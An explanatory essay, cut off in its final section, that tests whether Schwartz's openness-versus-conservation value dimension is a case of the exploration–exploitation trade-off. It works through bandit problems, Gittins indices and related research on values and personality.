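# Openness to change and conservation as a case of the exploration–exploitation trade-off

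## Schwartz's value dimension, the exploration problem, and the claim that joins them

Openness to change and conservation are opposite ends of a dimension in the theory of basic human values, which the social psychologist Shalom H. Schwartz set out in 1992. People near the openness end give most weight to independence, novelty and excitement, while those near the conservation end give most weight to safety, self-restraint and custom. People of any political view can hold conservation values, which are distinct from political conservatism.

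The exploration–exploitation trade-off comes from a separate literature on how an agent should choose when it knows some options better than others. Exploration means choosing a less well-known option because what the agent learns may improve its later choices. Exploitation means choosing the option with the highest expected reward given what the agent already knows. The two trade off because a single choice often cannot do both.

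The opposition between openness to change and conservation resembles the exploration–exploitation trade-off. This suggests that the opposition is one form of the trade-off, and that an artificial learner might therefore show something similar. Whether this claim holds depends a good deal on what Schwartz takes values to be and how he measures them.

### What a value is

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. (In machine learning, "value" means an amount of expected reward.) Attitudes and norms are narrower, usually concerning a particular action or object. People also rank their values by priority, and this ranking matters for behaviour because most actions serve some values and work against others. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations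 across Nations*, gives the example of churchgoing, which may express tradition, conformity and security but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The table lists the values in their order around the circle described below.

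| Value | Goal | Group | Relation to anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently: choosing, creating, exploring | Openness to change | Growth |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | Growth |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Partly openness to change, partly self-enhancement | Growth |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement | Both |
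| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Self-protective |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation | Self-protective |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation | Self-protective |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Self-protective |
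| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence | Growth |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence | Growth |

Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third requirements, since people who live together must hold back impulses that might hurt others. Self-direction comes from an organism's need for mastery and the demand for autonomy when dealing with other people. *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Utility* (2021), an AI paper with an appendix on Schwartz's definitions, traces security to basic requirements of individuals and groups, and hedonism to bodily needs and the pleasure of satisfying them. *VISA* (2026), a paper on fitting language models to individual users' values, traces stimulation to a need for variety that keeps the organism at its best level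 of activation.

None of the three requirements is a need to find out about uncertain options, although the definition of self-direction includes the word "exploring" and a need for mastery is at least close to a need to learn. Stimulation fits the claim less well than its name suggests, because someone short of activation gets what she needs from the novelty itself, whether or not she learns anything she can use later.

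### The circle

*Whose Values?* (2025), a study of values in social media, reports that Schwartz based his original theory on a 56-item questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. By the time of his proposal for the European Social Survey, he had 210 samples from 67 countries, totaling 64,271 respondents.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle according to what happens when someone acts on them. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one act can serve both. Accepting a custom, for example, satisfies both tradition and conformity, because each calls for submission to outside expectations. These two are so close that Schwartz puts them in a single wedge. Values far apart on the circle conflict. Stimulation is opposite tradition because pursuing novelty tends to undermine old customs. On the circle's other main dimension, achievement is opposite benevolence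 because seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping others.

These conflicts arise within single acts. Schwartz (2022) points out that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. The exploration problem has the same structure. A diner can't eat at a familiar and an unfamiliar restaurant in one sitting, though she can alternate through the week. This parallel is only weak evidence that openness and conservation are a case of the exploration–exploitation trade-off, because any two goals that compete for the same time have this structure.

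Schwartz has always treated the circle of values as a continuum, like a colour wheel, with borders drawn partly for convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) redrew the borders to give 19 narrower values, and found support for the finer division in 15 samples totalling 6,059 people from ten countries. They split self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action, and security into personal and societal security. They expected freedom of thought to conflict most with tradition, and freedom of action to conflict most with the part of conformity that concerns rules. They also warned that distances around the circle may be unequal, so values that look directly opposite are not necessarily the ones that conflict most. "Openness against conservation" therefore covers several conflicts, and the exploration claim could be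 right about only some of them.

Schwartz also divides the circle into self-protective and growth values, a distinction closer to the vocabulary of learning. In his account, people pursue the self-protective values (power, security, conformity and tradition) to cope with "anxiety due to uncertainty in the social and physical world". The growth values (hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence) express motives free of anxiety. Achievement belongs to both groups. Conservation falls wholly on the self-protective side and openness wholly on the growth side, as we would expect if the claim is right.

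But the line between self-protective and growth values is not the line between conservation and openness. Power is a self-protective value but not a conservation value, and benevolence is a growth value but not an openness value. If attitude to uncertainty alone explained people's values, people who prize power should resemble people who prize security, and kindness to one's friends should go with a taste for the unknown. It is also unclear whether anxiety about uncertainty and the exploration problem concern the same thing, since uncertainty is a burden to an anxious person but can be a reason to try an option for a learner with time to use what it finds out.

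### How the questionnaires produce an opposition

Schwartz built two main instruments. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate abstract items such as "pleasure (gratification of desires)" as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire is easier, and eleven-year-olds can complete it. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in his own original way. They rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The score for a value is the average of the ratings for its items. The European Social Survey uses a version of the questionnaire with 21 portraits.

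Some of the items mix trying new things in order to learn with tolerating risk, and the exploration claim depends on separating the two. One stimulation portrait describes a person who tries new things, and another describes a person who takes risks and seeks adventures. One security portrait describes a person who avoids danger. But a person can be risk-averse, preferring a safer option over one with the same or a higher expected reward, even when they know all the odds and have nothing left to find out. A high stimulation score could therefore reflect either an interest in learning from new things or a tolerance for risk.

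Some respondents rate nearly every value as important, while others stay near the middle of the scale. Schwartz considers it critical to correct for this because, he argues, trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure the values' relative importance. The usual correction is centring, which means subtracting each person's mean rating from all of that person's ratings. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores in its instructions for the 21-item scale.

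Centring creates some opposition by arithmetic. Suppose Mira rates openness at 6 and each of the other three groups of values at 4, while Jon rates all four groups at 4. Mira's mean is 4.5 and Jon's is 4, so after centring Mira has +1.5 on openness and −0.5 on conservation, and Jon has zero on both. They rated conservation the same, but Mira now appears to care less about it than Jon does, only because she cares more about openness.

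The general rule is short. If a person's *k* centred scores always add up to zero, the variance of their sum is zero too. With equal spreads, this forces the average correlation between them to be −1/(*k* − 1). For ten values that is about −0.11, and for four groups of equal size about −0.33, whatever the respondents believe. (Actual scales meet these conditions only roughly, since some values have more items than others.)

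Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined ratings without the correction. Across five samples, between 76% and 100% of the pairs among the ten values correlated positively. The sample with 100% consisted of 327 British psychology students, and those who rated stimulation higher tended to rate tradition higher too. When Borg and Bardi placed persons and values in one three-dimensional space, the values still formed a circle on a plane within it, and people's positions relative to that plane matched their mean ratings. The order of the values therefore seems to be a real finding, while the negative correlation between openness and conservation seems to be partly a product of the method.

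There is a reasonable defence of centring. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, argues that the correction is tied to the definition of values, and reports a simulation in which centred scores were more accurate under some conditions. Borg and Bardi, however, think that a high mean may mean that values guide a person more in general. Moeller (2015), in *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies*, adds that subtracting personal means alters the covariances so much that factor analysis and multiple regression become unsuitable. Centred scores look right for finding out which of two goals a person would put first, but they are much weaker evidence that people experience openness and conservation as rivals, because centring itself produces part of the opposition between them.

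The largest study of the matter, *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018), combined ten surveys from 104 countries, using centred scores. It found that openness was negatively related to conservation, as the theory predicts, but also to self-transcendence, its neighbour on the circle. The opposition between growth and self-protection, the part of the theory that mentions uncertainty, was pronounced only in economically more developed countries. Elsewhere, values divided mainly by whether they concern oneself or other people. If this opposition reflected a universal problem of learning, it should be pronounced in poorer countries too, so the result is some evidence against interpreting the circle in terms of attitudes to the unknown.

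### Exploration and exploitation at lunch

A woman starts work in a new town and buys lunch near her office every day. One café reliably serves lunches she rates 7 out of 10. She has never tried the place next door. She thinks there is a 25% chance that its lunches are a 9 and a 75% chance that they are a 5, for an average of 6. One visit would tell her whether they are a 9 or a 5.

If today is her only day in town, she should go to the café. If she has ten lunches ahead of her, she should go next door. The visit costs her one point on average today. With a chance of one in four it also shows her somewhere two points better than the café, and she can eat there on each of the nine days left, a gain of 4.5 points on average. If the food is bad, she goes back to the café. The costs and gains balance at three lunches, and from four upwards it pays to try the new place. The number of choices still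 to come, over which information can pay off, is the horizon. (Decision theorists study the general case as the bandit problem: repeated choice among options with unknown rewards, where the agent sees only the reward of the option it picks.)

Other people may make the same choices for reasons that have nothing to do with this calculation. A man who is bored with the café may eat next door on his last day in town, when he can no longer use what he learns. Another regular may stay with the café for years because her parents ate there, and would stay even if a friend she trusted told her the food next door was a 9. Someone watching them for a day would call him an explorer and her an exploiter. Watching them for longer, through a few changes of circumstance, would show how they differ from the newcomer.

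### The claim in premises

The claim can be reconstructed as a five-step argument, which should not be attributed to Schwartz. The closest his 2022 account comes to it is the remark about anxiety and uncertainty.

1. Any agent that learns from the results of its own choices must trade the unknown against the known.
2. People are agents of this kind.
3. Openness to change favours unknown options, and conservation favours known ones.
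4. So the dimension from openness to conservation expresses the exploration–exploitation trade-off.
5. Artificial learners face the same trade-off, so they should show something like the dimension.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, though people also learn by watching others, which can spare them from having to try things themselves.

There is some evidence for step 3. Schwartz reports that valuing stimulation, hedonism and self-direction is associated with readiness to adopt innovative practices, such as using the internet when it was new, and that valuing conformity, tradition and security is associated with reluctance. He also expects a challenging job offer to attract people who value stimulation and to look threatening to people who value security. In both cases, people choose between a less familiar option and a more familiar one. But much of conservation has little to do with familiarity.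 For example, a man who holds back a rude remark shows conformity in Schwartz's sense, but he knows quite well what would happen if he made it, so he isn't avoiding an unknown option.

Step 4 is the weak point. Openness involves favouring the unknown, but people can do that for reasons other than gaining information, as the bored man at lunch does. Step 5 has the same problem. In addition, an artificial learner may face the trade-off during training without carrying any general preference for the new or the familiar into its later behaviour.

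### Four tests

To judge step 4 in a particular case, we need to be able to tell an exploration–exploitation trade-off from a conflict that only resembles one. A conflict counts as such a trade-off if it meets four conditions.

1. The options differ in how well the agent knows them.
2. Trying the lesser-known option yields information that the agent can use later.
3. The right balance shifts with the horizon, with uncertainty and with the rate at which the world changes.
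4. Both sides serve one objective.

The first condition excludes many real conflicts. In a laboratory game that Schwartz describes, 90 participants in Israel chose how to divide money between themselves and an unidentified partner. The cooperative option meant giving up 0.20 euros so that the partner received 0.80. Among people who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups. The values traded off against each other and strongly affected behaviour. But the participants knew what each division would pay, and neither the kind option nor the greedy one was less familiar.

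The second condition is that the information must be useful. Schwartz's definition of stimulation covers both moving to a foreign country and making a single parachute jump for the thrill. A person who moves at twenty-five learns a great deal about living in that country and can act on it for decades, but the jump teaches her little that bears on later choices.

The third condition is the most useful in practice because it gives testable predictions. A learner should explore more when she has a longer horizon. If two untried options have the same expected reward, she should try the one she is less sure about, which is the opposite of what risk aversion predicts. Faster change gives her reasons both to explore more and to explore less. When cooks come and go, last year's verdict on the café is out of date and worth checking, but whatever the newcomer learns next door will also go out of date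 sooner.

Showing that values change with circumstances isn't enough to support the claim that openness and conservation reflect an exploration–exploitation trade-off. Schwartz reports that people in jobs with freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less, and he explains that people give more importance to values they can attain. Security and power, however, become more important when people lack them. A learner balancing exploration and exploitation would also change its priorities, but in response to the value of information, so the claim requires people's priorities to change in the same direction as the learner's.

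Schwartz's theory and the exploration problem seem furthest apart on the fourth condition. The newcomer has a single aim, good lunches, and exploring and exploiting are both means to it. If someone proved to her that the café was the best in town, she would stop exploring and lose nothing. But in Schwartz's theory, the values are themselves the goals. A person who prizes self-direction wants to choose her own way of life even if someone else would choose equally well for her. Someone who prizes tradition keeps a festival for the sake of tradition, not because it is the best option she has found so far.

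A defender of the claim can reply that openness and conservation both serve a more basic objective. Schwartz holds that the ten values are probably universal because they help people cope with the requirements of existence, so that objective could plausibly be survival. On this reading, evolution or culture roughly solved the exploration problem by giving people a liking for the new or the familiar, rather than having them calculate. This makes the claim more credible but also harder to refute, since almost any taste could have been useful to someone's ancestors. The third condition still applies. If likings replace calculation, they should at least shift in the right direction when the horizon shortens or the world becomes less stable, even if there are exceptions such as the bored man who still eats next door on his last day in town.

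## When a learner should try something new: the bandit problem worked through

In the bandit problem, a learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine, and the textbook example is a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds. Statisticians more often think of clinical trials. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) treats a trial as a choice of treatment for one patient after another. Each recovery is a reward, and the doctors learn from each result only about the treatment that patient received.

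A policy is the learner's rule for choosing, given what it has observed so far. Researchers often judge a policy by its regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with someone who knew the best option from the start. Over *T* choices,

regret = *T* × (success rate of the best option) − (expected number of successes under the policy).

Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 30%, and doctors toss a coin to choose between them for each of 148 patients. They can expect about 59 recoveries. Giving everyone the better treatment would have led to an expected 74, so their regret, the shortfall, is about 15. Learning nearly always involves some regret, but regret grows more slowly under a good policy than under a bad one.

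### Up to three choices, by hand

The newcomer in the lunch example found out everything about the second café in one visit. Usually a single try reveals much less. Suppose a known option gives a reward of 1 with probability *s* and otherwise nothing, and an unknown option gives the same reward with probability *p*. The learner knows *s* but nothing about *p*, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *a* successes and *b* failures, her estimate of *p* is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2), which is 1/2 before any try, 2/3 after one success, 1/3 after one failure and 3/4 after two successes.

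With one choice left, the unknown option yields 1/2 on average, and she can't use what she learns from it. She should take the unknown option only if *s* is below 1/2.

With two choices left, trying the unknown option brings in 1/2 on average straight away. Half the time it succeeds, and she stays with it and expects 2/3 from the second choice. The other half of the time it fails, and she goes back to the known option and expects *s*. The total is

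1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × *s*) = 5/6 + *s*/2.

Taking the known option twice gives an expected total of 2*s*. The two totals are equal at *s* = 5/9, or about 0.556, so she should try the unknown option even if the known one gives a reward slightly more than half the time.

With three choices left, a success on the first try leaves her with an estimate of 2/3 and two more choices. She tries again. If she succeeds a second time, which has a probability of 2/3, she stays and expects 3/4. If she fails, her estimate falls to 1/2 and she switches to the known option. Those two choices are worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × *s*) = 7/6 + *s*/3. If her very first try fails, she takes the known option twice and gets 2*s*. The whole plan is worth

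1/2 + 1/2 × (7/6 + *s*/3) + 1/2 × 2*s* = 13/12 + 7*s*/6,

against 3*s* for never trying. These are equal at *s* = 13/22, or about 0.591.

The threshold rises because the learner can drop a bad option after one try but keep a good one for all her remaining choices. This result does not depend on her enjoying novelty or tolerating risk.

### An endless future

A learner often doesn't know when a series of choices will end. The usual model applies a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1, so that a reward *k* choices from now is worth *d*ᵏ times as much as the same reward now. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, interpret 1 − *d* as the probability that the whole experiment ends at any given time. At a discount factor of 0.9 the learner can expect about ten choices, and at 0.99 about a hundred.

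The threshold for this endless case is the Gittins index, after the statistician John Gittins, who published the solution with D. M. Jones in 1974. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, finds it by setting the unknown option against a sure reward λ per choice. Write *m* for the current estimate of *p*, and *V*(*a*, *b*) for the most the learner can expect to gain over the sure reward, given *a* successes and *b* failures. Then

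*V*(*a*, *b*) = the larger of 0 and *m* − λ + *d* × [*m* × *V*(*a* + 1, *b*) + (1 − *m*) × *V*(*a*, *b* + 1)].

The zero stands for giving up on the option for good. The index is the lowest λ at which *V* is zero, that is, the smallest sure reward for which the learner would not try the option. Each *V* depends on later ones, so a computer starts far in the future, where another result would hardly change the estimate, and works backwards. The hand calculation above worked the same way over three steps.

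The table lists the thresholds for an untried option. The figures for 40 and 80 choices come from Villar and colleagues. They are values of an index Peter Whittle introduced in 1988, a finite-horizon relative of the Gittins index. Katehakis and Derman give discounted totals, which have to be multiplied by 1 − *d* to get the thresholds (when *d* is 0.9, their 7.028 becomes 0.703).

| Choices left | Try the unknown option if the known one pays with a probability below |
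|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.591 |
| 40 | 0.811 |
| 80 | 0.856 |
| Endless, discount 0.5 | 0.559 |
| Endless, discount 0.75 | 0.621 |
| Endless, discount 0.9 | 0.703 |
| Endless, discount 0.99 | 0.870 |

The last row shows that a learner with a long future should pass up an option that yields a reward 86% of the time to try one she knows nothing about.

Gittins and Jones proved more generally that, with any number of unknown options, the learner can work out each option's index separately and always choose the highest. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The theorem's main conditions are that the learner takes one option at a time and that the others don't change in the meantime.

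Even this optimal learner can end up with the worse option. At a discount factor of 0.9, a single failure lowers the index of the untried option from 0.70 to 0.50. Someone with a known option at 0.6 should therefore try the new one, but if the first try fails, she should go back to the known option and stay there. If the new option really pays 90% of the time, she has at least a one in ten chance of losing it this way. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, report more generally that a learner who follows the Gittins rule eventually settles on one option permanently, with a positive probability that it isn't the best one. Someone who always sticks to the familiar may therefore have already explored exactly as much as was sensible.

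### Simpler rules

Gittins indices take work to compute, and most applications use a simpler rule. The simplest is the greedy rule, which always takes the option with the highest current estimate. It can abandon the better option too early. Suppose the known option succeeds 40% of the time and the unknown one 80%. A greedy learner tries the unknown option because her starting estimate for it, 1/2, is higher than 0.4. One time in five the first try fails, her estimate drops to 1/3, and she never tries that option again.

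Epsilon-greedy choice repairs this with chance. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the option with the best estimate, and with probability ε she picks one at random from the whole set. She will eventually learn about everything, but if ε stays fixed she also goes on paying for it. With two options that pay 0.7 and 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, she takes the worse one at least 5% of the time and loses at least one unit of reward per hundred choices, for ever. (Shrinking ε over time avoids this.)

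Softmax choice makes the better-looking options more likely without ruling out the others. If *Q* is the estimate for an option, the learner chooses it with probability

e^(*Q*/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(*Q*/τ) over all the options),

where τ, the temperature, sets how much the differences matter. For estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, a temperature of 0.1 gives the better option 88% of the choices, and a temperature of 1 gives it only 55%. A higher temperature means higher entropy, which is a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices.

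Neither epsilon-greedy nor softmax accounts for how much the learner already knows about each option. Both treat an option tried a thousand times the same as one tried once if their estimated values are equal. In a record of someone's behaviour, such exploration looks just like carelessness.

Upper confidence bounds direct the exploration towards what the learner knows least about. In the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer developed in 2002, the learner takes the option with the highest

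estimate + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of choices so far and *n* the number of times she has tried this option. Say that after 100 choices she has tried one option 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.5. The first scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and the second 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so she takes the second. She acts as though each option were about as good as the evidence still allows. Researchers have built related bonuses for novelty into artificial "curious" agents.

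William Thompson's 1933 rule uses chance to get a similar effect. The learner draws one plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. If the known option has a success rate of 0.6, a draw for an untried option exceeds that 40% of the time. The figure is 64% after one success, 16% after one failure and about 6% after two failures. Her chance of trying an option therefore equals the probability, given her current beliefs, that it is the best.

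Villar and colleagues compared several of these rules in 10,000 simulated trials with 148 patients each, in which one treatment worked for 50% of patients and the other for 30%. The table's last column gives statistical power, the chance that a trial ends with firm evidence that the better treatment works better than the other.

| Rule | Average recoveries | Regret | Statistical power |
|---|---|---|---|
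| Even randomisation | 59.17 | 14.83 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 64.85 | 9.15 | 80% |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.03 | 7.97 | 80% |
| Greedy | 67.75 | 6.25 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.21 | 3.79 | 36% |
| Whittle index | 70.73 | 3.27 | 28% |

Greedy choice beat both Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds on average here, partly because the trial was short and partly because Villar and colleagues used a cautious form of Thompson sampling that starts close to an even split. But greedy choice is riskier than its average suggests, because a greedy doctor sometimes gets stuck with the worse treatment. Its results varied much more from trial to trial, with a spread of 12.0 recoveries against 7.1 for the Gittins index.

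### The least that learning can cost

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how well any policy can do in the long run. It applies to policies that work reasonably well on every problem of a given kind, which excludes, for example, a policy that always takes the first option and is sometimes lucky. Such a policy must go on trying each inferior option, and over a large number *T* of choices it must try it at least about

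ln *T* / KL(*p*, *p**)

times, where *p* is the success rate of the inferior option and *p** that of the best. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from the inferior option reveal that it is not as good as the best. For options that either pay or don't,

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The logarithm comes from the amount of evidence the learner needs before dropping an option. A learner that drops the best option by mistake loses reward in proportion to *T*, so it has to keep the chance of that mistake to about 1/*T*. Each try of the inferior option adds about KL to the strength of the evidence, so getting the chance of error down to 1/*T* takes about ln *T* / KL tries.

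For success rates of 0.3 and 0.5, KL is about 0.082. The formula gives roughly 84 tries of the worse option in the first thousand choices and another 84 over the following 999,000. For rates of 0.45 and 0.5, it gives about 2,760 tries of the worse option over the same million choices, because the two options are harder to tell apart. These figures are approximate because the theorem concerns the limit of very large *T*. In the 148-patient trial, for example, the Gittins rule had lower regret than the formula gives.

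According to Lai and Robbins, a learner should explore less and less often but never stop, whereas a learner who follows Gittins eventually stops. The two rules differ because Gittins maximizes discounted reward, while Lai and Robbins minimize regret, which counts every choice equally. Discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, so at some point the expected benefit of another try no longer justifies the reward given up. The two approaches are closer when the number of choices is known and finite. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that a finite-horizon version of the Gittins rule has near-optimal regret when rewards and prior beliefs follow a normal distribution. The right amount of exploration depends on how much the future counts, so there is no single correct amount against which to measure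 a person or a machine.

### Horizon, uncertainty and change

Chakravorty and Mahajan cite a proof that an option's Gittins index never falls as the discount factor rises, meaning as the learner gives more weight to future rewards. As the discount factor approaches one, the best policy is to choose the option with the fewest failures so far and to break ties by choosing the one with the most successes.

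Uncertainty has the same effect. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* contains a proof that, for normally distributed rewards, the index never falls as the learner's initial uncertainty grows. This effect can be strong enough to reverse a ranking. In Villar and colleagues' tables, one treatment has succeeded once in three tries and another five times in ten, which puts the estimates at 0.4 and 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, or with 80 patients left, the doctors should give the next patient the treatment with the worse record. With 40 patients left, the ranking narrowly flips (0.6067 against 0.6075), and for the last patient the doctors should go by the estimates alone.

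Risk aversion discourages people from choosing uncertain options, whereas the drive to explore encourages it. To separate the two, researchers can offer people two options with the same average record, one of them barely tested, and check whether people choose the barely tested one more often when they have more choices left to make.

The problem is harder when an option's success rate can change even while nobody is choosing it. Whittle called this a restless bandit, and the Gittins theorem doesn't apply to it. Whittle's index doesn't exist for every restless bandit and isn't always optimal when it does, but Villar and colleagues report that it is usually close to optimal.

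Extending the two-choice example slightly shows both effects of change. Suppose that between choices there is a probability *c* that the unknown option's success rate is replaced by a fresh draw from 0 to 1, without the learner seeing it happen. A success then raises her estimate to 2/3 − *c*/6 instead of 2/3, and the threshold for trying falls from 5/9 to 5/9 − *c*/18. This kind of change therefore discourages exploration, and if *c* is 1, what she learned is useless and the threshold is back at 1/2.

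Suppose that she tried the option, it failed, and she left it alone. In a stable world she would never have reason to try it again. With a 10% chance of change per round, her estimate drifts from 1/3 back towards 1/2, reaching 0.44 after ten rounds, and she also becomes less sure of it. At some point the option may be worth trying again. Which of the two effects is larger depends on the speed of change and the length of the horizon, so without further assumptions the theory does not predict that people should explore more in unstable times.

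Several respectable rules would fail part of the third of the four tests, which requires the balance to shift with horizon, uncertainty and change. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds respond to uncertainty but contain no term for the number of choices left, so a learner using Thompson's rule would still take an untried option 40% of the time on her last choice in the example above. Softmax with a fixed temperature responds to neither uncertainty nor the number of choices left. If people's exploration doesn't shrink as their horizon does, they may be using a shortcut of this kind, so the result would count against the claim about openness and conservation but wouldn't settle it. A preference for the less-tested option that grows with the horizon would be much stronger evidence in favour of the claim, because few other motives would produce it.

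The theory also assumes that a bad try loses the learner only one reward, which is false when a bad choice can leave the learner unable to continue. Some researchers have studied "conservative bandits", in which the learner may explore only as long as its total reward stays close to that of an established policy. This limit on exploration comes from outside the trade-off, and it seems at least as close to what Schwartz means by security as exploitation is.

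### Which learners face the trade-off?

The claim's first premise was that any agent that learns from the results of its own choices must balance trying unfamiliar options against using familiar ones. This doesn't cover the many learners who can also see the results of options they didn't choose. An investor, for example, can follow the prices of shares she doesn't own, so she loses no information by holding the ones that look best. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, say the trade-off arises because the decision-maker never sees how the other options would have turned out.

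A learner that works from fixed data doesn't face the trade-off either, because it can't choose what to observe. Engineers often build such learners to avoid options that the data cover poorly, since no later experience will correct a mistake. This response to uncertainty looks like a preference for the familiar, but the learner isn't giving up any exploration. A language model also can't choose what it observes during its initial training on a fixed body of text, though later stages that reward its own outputs reintroduce exploration.

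Planners with a complete model of their situation are a less clear exception. A gambler who knows the odds at roulette learns nothing useful from another spin, but Scully and Terenin describe a problem, Pandora's box, in which the agent knows every probability and still has to explore. In their example, an open box contains 10, and the agent will keep the contents of only one box. It can pay 1 to open a box that holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, or pay 1 to open one that holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing.

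Opening the 14 box and then stopping is worth 11 on average, and the same plan with the 18 box is worth 10.6. The better plan, however, is to open the 18 box first and try the other only if it is empty, which is worth 11.4 against 11.3 for the reverse order. An index gives the right order directly. It is the sure amount at which opening a box would just cease to pay, which is 13 for the 18 box and 12 for the 14 box. So knowing the odds isn't enough to escape the trade-off. What matters is whether something stays hidden that a try would reveal and the agent could then use. (The learner with the uniform *p* was in the same position, since she knew exactly how likely each success rate was.)

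These cases don't refute the first premise, because their learners either don't learn from their own choices or do face the trade-off. But they weaken the fifth premise, which is about artificial learners, because many of those train on fixed data. The next two cases are direct counterexamples to the first premise.

In best-arm identification, the learner has a period of free testing and then has to name the best option. Nothing it earns during testing counts, so it should only explore. The simulated trials show how much this differs from earning along the way. With equal randomisation, the better treatment was detected 81% of the time and 59 patients were cured, while with the Gittins rule it was detected 36% of the time and 70 were cured. Whether the doctors have one objective or two depends on which patients they count. If they include all the future patients who will benefit from the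 finding, learning and curing serve the same objective over a longer horizon.

Bastani and colleagues give the other counterexample, showing that purely greedy choice can explore enough by accident. In their setting the learner sees some facts about each case before choosing, as a doctor does with each patient, and the reward of each option depends linearly on those facts. If the patients vary enough, a doctor who always prescribes what looks best for each patient will still use both drugs often, because each drug will look best for some patients. The formal condition, covariate diversity, is that whichever way the current estimates divide the patients, those on each side still vary in every direction. With two options and this condition, greedy choice has regret of the order of ln *T*, the best rate any policy can reach. Without the condition, or with more than two options, greedy choice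 reaches the best policy only with some probability, and otherwise its regret can keep growing at a constant rate.

Bastani and colleagues also propose a rule called Greedy-First, which starts greedy and switches to deliberate exploration only when a statistical test indicates that the estimates are not converging. They cite an experiment by Bietti and colleagues in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of exploring rules on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. This is good evidence that accidental exploration is common in problems where the cases vary. It is weaker evidence about a choice such as where to live, which a person makes a few times under similar circumstances.

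An agent faces the trade-off only if it sees the results of its own choices and no others, cares about its rewards while it is learning, and doesn't learn enough from the choices it would make anyway. Most people are in that position some of the time. But someone with strong conservation values and a varied life might learn nearly as much as a deliberate explorer, so her values would put her at little disadvantage.

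### Beyond statistics

The idea spread beyond statistics largely through the organisation theorist James G. March. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), he argued that organisations must divide their effort between refining what they already do and searching for something new. Refinement brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that responds to its own results tends to do increasingly more of it and may get stuck with an inferior practice. March also simulated an organisation whose members learn from a shared code of beliefs, which is updated from the beliefs of members who know better. When members adopted the code quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less, because they came to agree before the dissenters' knowledge had been added to the code.

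March used "exploration" broadly, to cover risk-taking, play and flexibility as well as search and experimentation. This list is close to what Schwartz means by stimulation and self-direction. But by the second of the four tests, risk-taking and play count as exploration only when they teach the learner something she can use. Part of the resemblance between openness to change and exploration therefore comes from March's broader use of the word.

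## Personality as the settings of a goal-seeking system

The psychologist Colin DeYoung has built a theory of personality around a notion of exploration similarly broad to March's, and his theory is closely related to the claim about openness and conservation. *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) treats a person as a system that pursues goals and corrects itself by feedback, the kind of system that cybernetics studies. The Big Five are the broad traits that most personality research uses: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience, which DeYoung calls Openness/Intellect. Openness to experience is a trait, meaning a stable pattern in how someone thinks, feels and acts, whereas Schwartz's openness to change is a group of values.

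### The cycle

In DeYoung's account, goal-seeking runs through five stages.

1. Goal activation: one goal becomes strong enough to guide behaviour.
2. Action selection: the person settles on a way to move towards it.
3. Action: she carries it out.
4. Outcome interpretation: she works out what the world is like now.
5. Goal comparison: she compares that with what she wanted. If they match, a new goal takes over. If not, she tries again or gives the goal up.

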